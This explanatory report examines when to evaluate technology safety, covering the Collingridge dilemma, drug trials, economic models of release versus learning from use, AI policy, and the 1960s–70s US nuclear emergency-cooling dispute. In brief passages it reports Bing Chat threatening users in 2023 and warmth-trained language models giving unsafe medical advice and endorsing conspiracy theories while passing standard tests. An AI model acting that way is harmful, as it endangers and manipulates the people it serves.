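# When to Test for Safety: Evaluation Before and After Society Depends on a Technology

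## Early and late safety evidence, and what dependence means

Safety evaluation means finding out what harm a technology can do, how often and to whom. Engineers and regulators can do this before release, while only a few people use the product, or after many people have come to rely on it. Early evidence is limited because it comes from laboratories and small groups of users, but it is easy to act on because the maker can still change the design and nobody loses much if the product is never sold. Once the product is widely used, there is much more evidence, drawn from large numbers of people under ordinary conditions. But by then factories, habits and other products depend on the technology, so acting on the evidence is slow and expensive.

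Regulators have faced this problem with fuels, vaccines, medicines and cars, and now face it with artificial intelligence (AI). Its severity varies with how dependent a society has become on the technology, which is not the same as how many people use it.

### Deployment, adoption and dependence

Deployment means putting a system into real use at any scale, even if only inside one company's offices. Adoption is the spread of a deployed system among users. Dependence means that withdrawing the system would do serious harm or cost a great deal, because alternatives, skills or spare capacity are gone.

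A technology can be widely used without society depending on it. If a phone game with a hundred million players vanished tomorrow, the players would be annoyed for a short time. An ambulance service's dispatch program might have only fifty users, but if it failed and nobody had kept up a paper procedure, people could die that night.

Dependence comes in degrees, and an outsider can look for four signs of it:

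- The alternatives have gone. Once the last bank branch in a town closes, a customer whose banking app fails has no counter to go to.
- People have lost the skill. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years may not manage the same trip with a paper map.
- Other systems assume that this one works. Nobody would design a thirty-storey block of flats without counting on the lifts.
- Withdrawal hurts the users. A house with only electric heating becomes dangerous if the supply stops in January.

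Someone can check all four without knowing whether the technology is safe. That is convenient, since safety is usually the question still open.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The timing problem is usually called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who set it out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) traces the argument to two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Somebody must know that the technology does or will do harm, and it must still be possible to change the technology to avoid that harm. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In the early stages, a society could control the technology but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. Later it knows enough, but changing the technology has become expensive and takes a long time, as Collingridge argued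 in a passage that Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

Collingridge's own example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the car's effects on social life. Now those effects are plain, but changing how people build and use cars is very hard. He called the 1908 situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the present one the "control horn".

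He attributed the control half of the dilemma to what he called entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Parson puts more weight on politics in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests the dilemma against some forty years of regulation. Parson argues that by the time the harm is clear, the technology has constituencies with an interest in keeping it.

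Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma through better forecasting, the usual approach. He denied that anyone can list the possible outcomes of a new technology and attach probabilities to them, though decision theorists usually assume that a person choosing under uncertainty can do at least that. So he worked on the control half of the dilemma. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that the damage is small and also quick and cheap to undo. In this report's terms, he wanted to keep the reversal cost (what it costs society to withdraw or replace a system already in use) low from the start.

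In practice, Collingridge favoured keeping several technical options alive and building many small units rather than a few very large ones. Where nobody knows what a correction would cost, he favoured the option with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice is wrong. Genus and Stirling list the features he treated as warnings, which were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He studied these features in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Such projects can gain economies of scale when everything goes well, but their mistakes are slow and expensive to correct. He also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become entrenched, since debate can sometimes reverse even a deep commitment.

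Keeping a technology correctable costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and Croy's main objection is that nobody can estimate that cost early on. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could have estimated what monitoring the air would cost or how much damage it would prevent. Developers can't spend all their money on detecting errors, so they have to decide how much to spend, which requires some of the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. Croy adds that a less flexible course can be reasonable when the problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

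This is a good objection to any rule for how much flexibility to seek. It is weaker against choosing between two designs that would do roughly the same job, because their unit size, lead time and capital cost are known from the start, even if their eventual harms are not. Croy concludes that foresight comes in degrees. People in 1990, for example, could predict the effects of an electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of a petrol car. Croy also concludes that a society developing several versions of a technology should make sure that some of them are easy to correct.

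History supports the moderate reading. Parson finds the tension between knowledge and control real and widespread, but not disabling. Most of the big successes in environmental, health and safety regulation involved harms that worked in familiar ways, even where the technology was new. A regulator who knows what a pollutant does to lungs doesn't need to understand every detail of how it is emitted. Control still came late in these cases, for example after millions of polluting cars were on the road, and Parson counts late control as a success only if the environment can recover from the damage done during the delay.

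The hard cases in his review involve a newly discovered mechanism of harm, such as chlorofluorocarbons' damage to the ozone layer, or a risk that depends mostly on how people behave with the technology, as with smartphones and driving. He also includes technologies, such as AI, that are so diffuse that nobody can say exactly what a rule should cover.

### Why early tests miss harms

A careful test before release can still miss a serious harm. Medicines show this most clearly, because drug trials are among the most demanding tests any product faces. According to *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs (Can We Have Both?)*, investigators in Europe and the United States have found serious adverse reactions in about 10% of the drugs allowed onto the market.

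A trial may miss a harm because it is rare. Trials usually enrol fewer than 3,000 people, and sometimes only a few dozen for a rare disease, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people will produce 0.3 injuries on average, and the chance that it produces none is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. If one injury does occur, the investigators will struggle to tell whether the drug caused it. A small rise in a common illness is also hard to trace to the drug, because each case looks ordinary.

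Trials can also miss harms that appear late, because they seldom last more than a year. An injury that takes five years to appear will not show up in a one-year trial, even one with three million participants. Money can buy more participants, but direct evidence of a slow harm comes only from waiting.

The painkiller rofecoxib shows how small, short trials can miss a drug's harms. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1999, and it quickly became a best-seller worldwide. Larger trials then showed that it raised cardiovascular risk, and it left the market. *Assessing short-term risk of ischemic stroke in relation to all prescribed medications* uses the case to illustrate that trials are typically short and that sponsors, because of the expense, often make them only large enough to detect the effect they hope for.

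Finally, the harm may arise only from how people use the system. Drug trials tend to leave out pregnant women, children, the elderly and patients who take several other drugs, all of whom may take the medicine once it is on sale. Trial staff also check that participants take the medicine correctly, while patients at home forget doses or take too many. A larger trial with the same entry rules would miss these harms too.

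Use matters even more for a product that people can put to almost any purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a study in which researchers trained some language models, the systems behind chatbots, to sound warm and empathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well as the more reliable models on standard tests. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that some harms surface only in deployment. It could equally mean that the standard tests measured the wrong things, since the researchers found the errors by experiment. Their other example is stronger evidence. In a medical setting, models with strong test scores still gave unsafe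 or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

### The evidence dilemma

AI policy has its own version of Collingridge's problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The UN's scientific panel on AI also warned governments in its preliminary report of July 2026 that clear evidence may arrive too late to be of use (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

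The evidence dilemma differs slightly from the one Collingridge described. His early regulator knows too little to justify acting at all. In the evidence dilemma, the early regulator can act but may get stuck with a bad rule, because laws become entrenched as technologies do.

One reply is that demanding evidence can cause the delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, written after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. They point to the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985, whose defenders called for more research in order to delay regulation. They also argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft patched Bing Chat after it began threatening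 users in 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A record without accidents is also weak evidence that none will happen, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

An industry can abuse a demand for proof, as tobacco companies did, but that doesn't mean everyone who makes the demand is abusing it, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating the people who ask for evidence as a single group. The stronger part of their case is the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it, for example by making them register a model, let outsiders assess its risks or report serious incidents. They argue that ignorance can be a fair reason to delay a ban, but that it is a reason to introduce a reporting duty quickly,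 because the reports provide the missing information.

They list fifteen rules of the second sort. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the European Union fully required developers to monitor and report on how people use their models after release and what effects this has. They respond to the complaint that such duties burden developers by arguing that the leading companies had already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. They also argue that the reports would lead to stricter laws, as some fear, only if lawmakers found the reports persuasive.

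The other reply starts from the opposite position but reaches a similar conclusion. Casper and colleagues criticise seventeen researchers who in 2024 asked that "highly committal policy" meet a high standard of evidence. Several of those researchers have since conceded that industries have used calls for evidence as an excuse for inaction, and they now want policy to speed up the production of evidence. Under their proposals, governments would encourage developers to test models before release and to publish the conditions, including who paid the testers and how much time and access they had. Authorities would collect reports of harm after release. The law would also protect outside researchers who, in good faith, break a company's terms of service to test a model's safeguards. They also favour agreeing in advance on which finding should trigger which response. For example, two officials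 who disagree about whether an AI model will ever help a novice make a weapon can still agree on what the developer must do if a test shows that it does.

Both replies are persuasive, but they address almost only the information half of Collingridge's dilemma. A regulator may learn from monitoring that a system is hurting people and still be unable to bring back alternatives that have closed, such as the bank branch. According to *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routine can all make a course of development hard or impossible to reverse. Bengio and colleagues observe that a few models already support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that repairs after deployment disrupt the organisations using them. A developer cannot recall a model at all once it has let the public download the weights, the numbers that make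 the model work. Of the fifteen rules that Casper and colleagues propose, the one most relevant to withdrawal would require developers only to document whether they have shutdown procedures.

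## How to decide between testing first and learning from use

A regulator deciding whether to release a new technology has to consider how hard it would be to withdraw, as well as how likely it is to cause harm. Economists have built several models of this choice. Some support faster release and others support delay, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how people discover harm and whether anyone can undo a release.

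### Reversal cost in a two-period model

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a regulator who must rule on an activity before knowing whether it does more good than harm. Their main application is company mergers, but they also have in mind new drugs, genetically modified crops and oil drilling in the wilderness.

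They write θ (theta) for the activity's net effect on social welfare in the first period of use, including the firm's profit. The regulator knows only how likely each value of θ is. The second period is n times as long as the first, after discounting, so an activity that continues adds nθ. Withdrawing it after the first period costs k, the reversal cost. A blocked activity is worth zero.

In this model, only use reveals θ, and one period is enough to reveal it exactly. The regulator then compares the harm still to come, −nθ, with the cost of withdrawal, k, and withdraws the activity if θ is below −k/n. As in the control half of the Collingridge dilemma, an activity with θ between −k/n and zero stays in place, even though the regulator would have blocked it at the start had it known θ.

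With E for an expected value and P for a probability, the expected welfare from releasing the activity and learning from use is:

W = E[θ] + n × P(θ ≥ −k/n) × E[θ | θ ≥ −k/n] − k × P(θ < −k/n)

The first term is the result of the first period, when everyone experiences both the good and the bad. The second term covers the second period, when only the activities worth keeping continue. The last term is the expected loss from withdrawals.

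Ottaviani and Wickelgren's first result is that the regulator should block the activity in advance only if E[θ] is negative and k is above a threshold. If E[θ] is positive, release is right whatever k is, because the regulator can always leave the activity alone afterwards. If E[θ] is negative, release can still be right because a harmful activity lasts for one period while a good one lasts for both, but this advantage shrinks as k rises.

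### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose θ is equally likely to be +10 or −14, and n is 3. E[θ] is −2, so the product does harm on average. If it turns out well, it adds 30 in the second period, and if it turns out badly, the regulator withdraws it at a loss of k. Release is therefore worth −2 + 15 − k/2, or 13 − k/2, which reaches zero at k = 26.

Leaving the harmful product in place would cause 42 units of further harm, so the regulator no longer withdraws it when k is above 42. The value of release is then four periods of the average effect, or −8.

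| Reversal cost k | If the product proves harmful, the regulator | Value of release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | withdraws it | 8 | release |
| 26 | withdraws it | 0 | either |
| 34 | withdraws it | −4 | block |
| 50 | leaves it in place | −8 | block |

At k = 34, the regulator would still withdraw a harmful product, but release is a mistake. A credible power of recall does not justify learning from use if a recall costs too much.

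Ottaviani and Wickelgren also show that the threshold for k rises if the second period is longer or the uncertainty about θ is greater. In the example, raising n to 5 moves the threshold from 26 to 46. Keeping the original n but making θ either +20 or −24, which leaves the average at −2, moves it from 26 to 56. More uncertainty favours release because the regulator keeps the whole of a larger gain and can cut short a larger loss. This depends on the first period being survivable and long enough to reveal the harm, so the argument for release fails for injuries that are slow to appear.

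Now suppose the regulator can buy a perfect test, which costs c and delays release by one period. Nobody uses the product in the first period, and only a good product goes on sale in the second, so testing is worth 15 − c. For k up to 42, testing is better than releasing the product and learning from use whenever c is below 2 + k/2, where 2 is the expected loss from a period of untested use and k/2 is the expected cost of withdrawal. Once k passes 26, though, blocking the product, which is worth zero, is better than releasing it, so the test is worth buying only if it costs less than 15.

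Testing is harder to justify for a product that looks good at the outset. If θ is +10 or −6, release is worth 17 − k/2 for k up to 18, and testing first is better only if c is below k/2 − 2. When k is below 4, even a free test isn't worth the delay.

### Imperfect tests

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose a test fails a share f of good products and passes a share m of harmful ones. In the original example, a product is equally likely to be good or harmful, failing a good one loses 30 of benefit, and passing a harmful one allows 42 of harm. The test is therefore worth 15(1 − f) − 21m − c. If it passes every good product and a fifth of the harmful ones, it is worth 10.8 − c. This beats releasing and learning only if c is below k/2 − 2.2, so if k is below 4.4, the regulator should not use the test even if it is free.

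A pass on this test lowers the chance of harm from one in two to one in six. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that their model can handle such a noisy signal, because the regulator faces the same decision as before but starts from the updated probabilities.

The harm reaches 42 if nobody checks the product again after it passes. Suppose instead that the second period lasts three years, one year of use reveals θ, and the reversal cost k is 10. A harmful product that passes the test then does 14 of harm and costs 10 to withdraw, so the test is worth 12.6 − c. A low reversal cost makes an imperfect test more valuable, because the harmful products it misses do less damage.

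A test can also consist of limited use. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either allows immediate release or requires the developer to try the system on a limited group of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide between general release and withdrawal. They prefer this rule to a tax on expected harm because developers tend to be more optimistic about risk than the rest of society, and a regulator can't set the right tax without knowing what each developer privately believes.

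In their model, a trial may produce no information, and even a successful one leaves some uncertainty. The chance that a trial is informative is (μ₁/κ)^α, where μ₁ is the number of users in the trial, κ is the number needed to make that chance 100%, and α is below 1. If α is one half, a trial with 1% of κ has a 10% chance of being informative, and one with 25% has a 50% chance. If κ is the whole population, only full release is certain to produce information.

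They write that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about its risks to society. They now cite the AI company Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave only restricted access to its Claude Mythos model.

### How firms respond to the threat of withdrawal

So far the firm has done whatever the regulator allows, but it may not launch if it expects to pay for a withdrawal. Suppose the firm in the original example earns 2 per period whether or not the product is harmful, and k is 20. The firm expects to earn 2 in the first period and 3 on average in the second, with an expected withdrawal cost of 10. It therefore expects to lose 5 and doesn't launch, even though release and learning would be worth 3 to society.

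Ottaviani and Wickelgren treat compensation as the best remedy. In the example, the government could pay the firm 5 at the start or promise it 10 if the product is withdrawn. The regulator could also promise never to review the product, but here that would leave society with −8. Such a promise makes sense only if the activity has a positive expected effect and the firm expects to earn less than society gains from the activities that would survive review. A merger might qualify if it cuts costs and passes most of the savings on to customers. For a product that could injure people, compensation looks much safer than a promise never to review it.

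The threat of withdrawal can also improve a firm's conduct. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook may have limited message forwarding on WhatsApp partly to win goodwill with policymakers.

Less helpfully, a firm can try to raise k, the cost of withdrawal. If the firm in the example can push k from 20 to above 42 after approval, the regulator will leave even a harmful product in place. The firm then earns 8 over the two periods instead of expecting to lose 5, while the value to society falls from 3 to −8. A regulator who expects this should block the product, and society then loses the benefits of learning from use. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove more generally that a firm free to choose k will set it higher than is good for society, unless the regulator can commit in advance to punishing this.

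Their example is again Facebook, which bought WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014 with the approval of the US and European competition authorities. Six years later, the US Federal Trade Commission sued the company for anti-competitive behaviour. By then Facebook had begun integrating the two platforms, which would make a break-up harder. In October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp all went down at once, affecting billions of people. The outage shows that the services had become hard to separate, but Facebook may have integrated them to save money rather than to prevent a break-up.

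A firm's incentive to keep the cost of withdrawal, k, low depends on who pays it. In the basic model the firm pays all of k, which gives it some reason to keep k low in case withdrawal happens. If part of the cost falls on other people, Ottaviani and Wickelgren expect the firm to concentrate on raising that part. Dependence on a technology shifts some of the cost to others in this way. Once the last bank branch has closed, for example, customers bear much of the cost of losing the bank's app, so the bank has little reason to keep that cost down.

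Regulators should also be wary of a firm's own estimate of k. Ottaviani and Wickelgren cite a review by Kwoka and Valletti of past company break-ups that went well, leading to lower prices and more innovation. In these cases, undoing a merger was evidently more practical than defenders of mergers tend to suggest.

### Whether slower adoption is safer

A regulator can often control the pace of adoption as well as the decision to release. The idea that waiting has value when a choice cannot be undone goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974). Someone who waits gives up some benefit now but can still choose either way when more information arrives. Work in that tradition assumes that the information arrives whatever anyone does. The same reasoning applies to a company buying AI software, and *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) adds the option of a pilot, which costs less than full deployment and lets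 the company learn something before it commits. However, that study concerns private profit, and a company's pilot may not detect harm to outsiders.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the waiting argument to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. In their 2023 working paper, society doesn't know whether the technology will lead to a "disaster", meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so more industries can safely adopt it.

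The planner brings the technology into an industry once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on the chance that a disaster is coming, how soon it would arrive, the chance that the industry could not switch back, and the damage if it couldn't. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of twenty years if one is, and a one-half chance that an industry cannot switch back. After twenty years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after forty it falls to about 3%. Full adoption takes about forty years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost sixty if it grows by 3.8%.

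In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, because most of the benefit lies in the distant future. They discount the future at 4% a year, which almost cancels out growth of 3.8%. The sixty-year figure therefore depends heavily on the discount rate, and it would be unwise to use it as a timetable.

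The case for delay also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mainly for simplicity and acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk. If harm appears only in use, a country that waits forty years to adopt the technology will learn nothing about the danger by waiting.

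*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) builds a model around that objection. In the 2024 draft, AI brings a benefit b per unit of adoption and, with probability μ, damage d that is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner discovers this in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so it rises from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

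If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt either fully or not at all. Full adoption is worth b − μd in the first period. In the second, the planner keeps AI only if it is harmless, which adds δ(1 − μ)b, where δ is the weight on the future. Full adoption is therefore better than none if μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus.) Without learning, the limit would be b/d, which is lower. So a planner who expects AI to do somewhat more harm than good should still adopt it, learn whether it is harmful, and withdraw it if it is.

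The choice between testing first and learning from use changes when adoption is irreversible. The table shows Gans's payoffs for illustrative values of b = 1, d = 2 and δ = 0.9.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | full | full |
| 40% | full | 78% |
| 50% | full | 50% |
| 60% | full | none |
| 70% | none | none |

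With these numbers and no learning, the planner would adopt fully below 50% and not at all above it. If adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes an optimistic planner (at 40%, for example) more careful and leads a slightly pessimistic one (at 52%) to adopt partially as an experiment. So Gans's case for speed is strong only where adoption is reversible. His policy advice is milder than the reversible model would suggest. In his opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

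Whether testing first or learning from use works better depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work when conditions of use resemble those in the laboratory, giving medicines and building codes as examples. He thinks they work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, a trial in schools might show that AI makes assessment harder and discourages students, but miss new ways of learning that take longer to develop. In that case, testing first could delay something useful.

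How widely a product must be used before we learn about its harms is also an empirical question. If a product injures one user in ten, a trial with thirty users has a 96% chance of including at least one injury, and giving it to a million people would teach us little more while injuring many more of them. If it injures one in a million, the chance of seeing at least one injury is about 1% with 10,000 users and about 10% with 100,000. For harms this rare, evidence grows almost in proportion to use, as Gans assumes, so his argument suits rare harms better than common ones. It is weak for harms that take a long time to appear, because rapid adoption exposes more people before the first injury is seen.

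### A cap on the rate of scaling

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by scaling up its technology and by waiting. The two can interact. For instance, a side effect may become visible only after enough people have used a product for enough time. Scaling is irreversible in the model, so the firm can pause but cannot return to a smaller scale.

The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is. It may escape part of the harm if the technology is dangerous, or collect an outsized share of the gains if it is beneficial. The regulator knows no more than the firm, and probably less, and cannot be sure what the firm will learn or when.

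Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how far the firm may scale the technology. At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm may stay below the cap without penalty, and the regulator revises it as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result across everything the firm might learn and every degree of this excess appetite for risk.

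In the proof, a firm that goes slower than the cap may have learned something bad, or may want to keep its options open in case bad news arrives. Because the firm likes risk more than society does, any reason that persuades it to hold back is good enough for society too. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the firm has discovered. It only has to stop the firm from going too fast when the firm's private information is encouraging.

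A cap is also easier to stick to than some of the promises in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, then of all the policies with the same worst-case guarantee, this cap is the only one the regulator would never want to replace later. The regulator therefore doesn't have to bind itself in advance.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains why a tax may not do the same job. In its model, a firm learns about a technology only by developing it, and the harms may be rare and extreme. Each step without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident, so it can remain just optimistic enough to continue, even when a regulator with the same beliefs would want to stop. Under a simple tax on each unit of development, the firm can therefore go so far that society's possible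 losses are unlimited. A hard quota stops the firm at a set point, which a regulator who also learns can move.

The result depends on firms wanting to scale faster than society would like. If a firm wants to scale more slowly than that, a cap does nothing, and a subsidy might be better. The result also depends on judging policies by their worst case, which is sensible for catastrophes but may be too cautious for small harms. Slower scaling also gives people time to develop safeguards. The basic model leaves this benefit out, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold when they add it. They leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it, and they think AI may still be some way from needing one.

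### When to abandon, adopt and withdraw

In the two-period model, a single round of use settles the question, but evidence usually builds up more gradually. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a regulator who updates the probability that a product is good as results come in. Before release, the results come from tests, which cost money. After release, they come from use, which costs nothing directly but does harm if the product is bad.

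The best policy sets three cutoffs for the probability that the product is good. The regulator tests the product until this probability either falls to s\*, and then abandons it, or rises to S\*, and then adopts it. After adoption, the regulator keeps the product on the market unless the probability falls to z\*, and then withdraws it. The withdrawal cutoff z\* lies between s\* and S\* or equals one of them.

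Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator stops testing a product if confidence in it falls to 20%, approves it if confidence reaches 80%, and withdraws it from sale if confidence later falls to 40%. At 60%, a new product would need more tests, while one already on sale could stay there. At 30%, a product on sale would have to be withdrawn, but one still in testing would be worth another trial, since a trial would harm fewer people than general sale.

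These cutoffs would be best if the regulator also ran and paid for the tests. In practice the firm pays, and it may capture only part of the benefit. A vaccine maker, for example, earns nothing from the people who avoid infection because others took the vaccine. If the benefit to others is large, the firm gives up on testing too soon. Henry and colleagues show that the regulator should then lower the cutoffs for approval and withdrawal, so that a successful test is worth more to the firm. The regulator should also shield the firm from liability for harm. They apply this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when several governments promised vaccine makers legal indemnity.

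If the outside benefit is small, the firm tests too much, because it profits from a good product but doesn't bear the full loss from a bad one. The regulator should then keep the ideal cutoffs and use liability to discourage the extra testing. If liability isn't available, the regulator should make approval and withdrawal stricter than the ideal. Lenient approval is therefore a way to encourage research that benefits other people, and the argument for it doesn't extend to every product with uncertain effects.

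In Henry and colleagues' basic model, withdrawal is final and the regulator receives nothing afterwards, but nobody pays a reversal cost. They say that they could easily add one. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's result suggests that early approval would then look less attractive, because correcting a mistake would cost more. The case for leniency is thus strongest for something like a vaccine that people can simply stop taking, and weaker for a system that hospitals or banks have reorganised themselves around.

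Their discussion of aircraft shows another difficulty with the basic model, in which harm from a bad product builds up steadily and the regulator can stop it at any point. With an airliner, the evidence that triggers withdrawal may be the crash itself. They describe US certification as lenient, with safety depending more on liability, and cite an audit which found that one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions on its own aircraft. Boeing's 737 MAX went from first flight to certification in 394 days, and two of the aircraft later crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

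## Nuclear reactors ordered before their safety research was done

In the late 1960s, American electricity companies ordered dozens of large nuclear reactors before engineers had shown by experiment that the emergency cooling would work. It is hard to learn about the safety of nuclear plants by running them, because the clearest evidence that a safety system is inadequate may be an accident, as with the 737 MAX. The owner of a finished plant can add pipes and valves but can do little to change the size of the building.

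In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated the plants, both to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to promotion and to nuclear weapons. A company first needed a construction permit, for which it did not have to submit final safety data, and later an operating licence. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), AEC officials knew this approach was debatable, but they wanted nuclear power to develop quickly and expected to settle the remaining safety questions during construction.

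### The ordering boom

In 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. The company expected to lose money on it and hoped to attract other buyers. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two firms lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Utilities had other reasons to buy. They had begun to link their networks, so the owner of a very large plant could sell its spare power, and a nuclear plant did not foul the air as coal did. Walker and Wellock give the sales:

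| Year | Reactors sold | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

The reactors were also getting bigger. Operating experience was limited to reactors of up to about 200 megawatts of electrical output, while Oyster Creek was to produce 515 and later designs 800 or 1,000. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation". It had seemed to work for coal plants until the mid-1960s, but by the end of the decade the largest coal units were disappointing their owners. Before Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, the AEC had already issued construction permits for 38 larger units, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

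The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. Each employee therefore had more than four times as many cases, and new designs made the applications harder to judge. The average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and over eighteen months in 1970. One utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. The staff also lacked analytical tools. *Containment Response Analytical Model Development*, an internal AEC memo from November 1971, described an "immediate need" for better ways to analyse how the containment buildings around reactors would respond to an accident. For the main types of containment building, the staff could independently calculate little more than the peak pressure.

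### The emergency cooling dispute

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fuel is still radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to pump in more water before the fuel melts. If that fails, the last barrier between the fuel and the public is the containment, a strong, nearly airtight structure around the reactor.

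Experts were confident that the containment of a small reactor would hold even if the fuel melted. But a large reactor gives off more heat after shutdown, and the manufacturers had not enlarged the containments in proportion. In October 1967, an AEC task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert, reported that a meltdown was improbable, but that molten fuel could breach the containment if the emergency cooling failed. From then on, the safety of people nearby depended mainly on the emergency cooling. The AEC had meanwhile become more willing to let utilities build near suburbs, where safety equipment had to provide some of the protection that distance had provided before.

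Hardly anyone had tested emergency cooling. Since the early 1960s the AEC had planned an experimental reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, to study what happens when the coolant escapes. Weak management, a design change and a shortage of money kept delaying it. Over the objections of its own safety staff, the AEC moved funds from this work to the fast breeder reactor, a new type that it hoped would provide almost unlimited energy.

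In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests with an electrically heated imitation core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the water escape and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the new water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break as the original coolant without reaching the core.

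The AEC's regulatory staff took the results seriously but did not think they proved that existing designs were fundamentally flawed. The test apparatus differed from a real plant in size, design, and the channels that directed the water. These differences were a fair reason not to predict from the tests that a full-size system would fail. But the researchers had not expected the result, and it cast doubt on the calculations engineers used to predict such accidents. The AEC was relying on similar calculations for plants it could not test.

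The AEC responded by trying to settle the matter quickly and quietly. For a time it withheld the results even from the congressional committee that supervised it. In June 1971, before an internal task force had finished studying the problem, it published interim criteria that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some utilities would have to run their reactors at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, called the criteria vague, and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared its doubts.

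Critics wanted the AEC to stop issuing licences and to shut the 11 plants then operating. Those plants were a small part of the problem, since utilities had bought 72 reactors between 1965 and 1968 alone. Companies had spent money, signed contracts and planned future electricity supplies around plants that had not yet produced any power. Much of the cost of changing course therefore built up before the plants began operating. If a regulator waits until a plant is finished to examine its safety, utilities may already depend on it.

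The AEC opened public hearings in early 1972. They took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made what Walker and Wellock call "some small but important revisions" to the interim criteria. It applied to all plants, so that the AEC would not have to argue the same questions in each licensing case. The hearings also exposed disagreement among the AEC's own experts and, together with other disputes, strengthened the case for separating regulation from promotion. Congress divided the agency in 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975.

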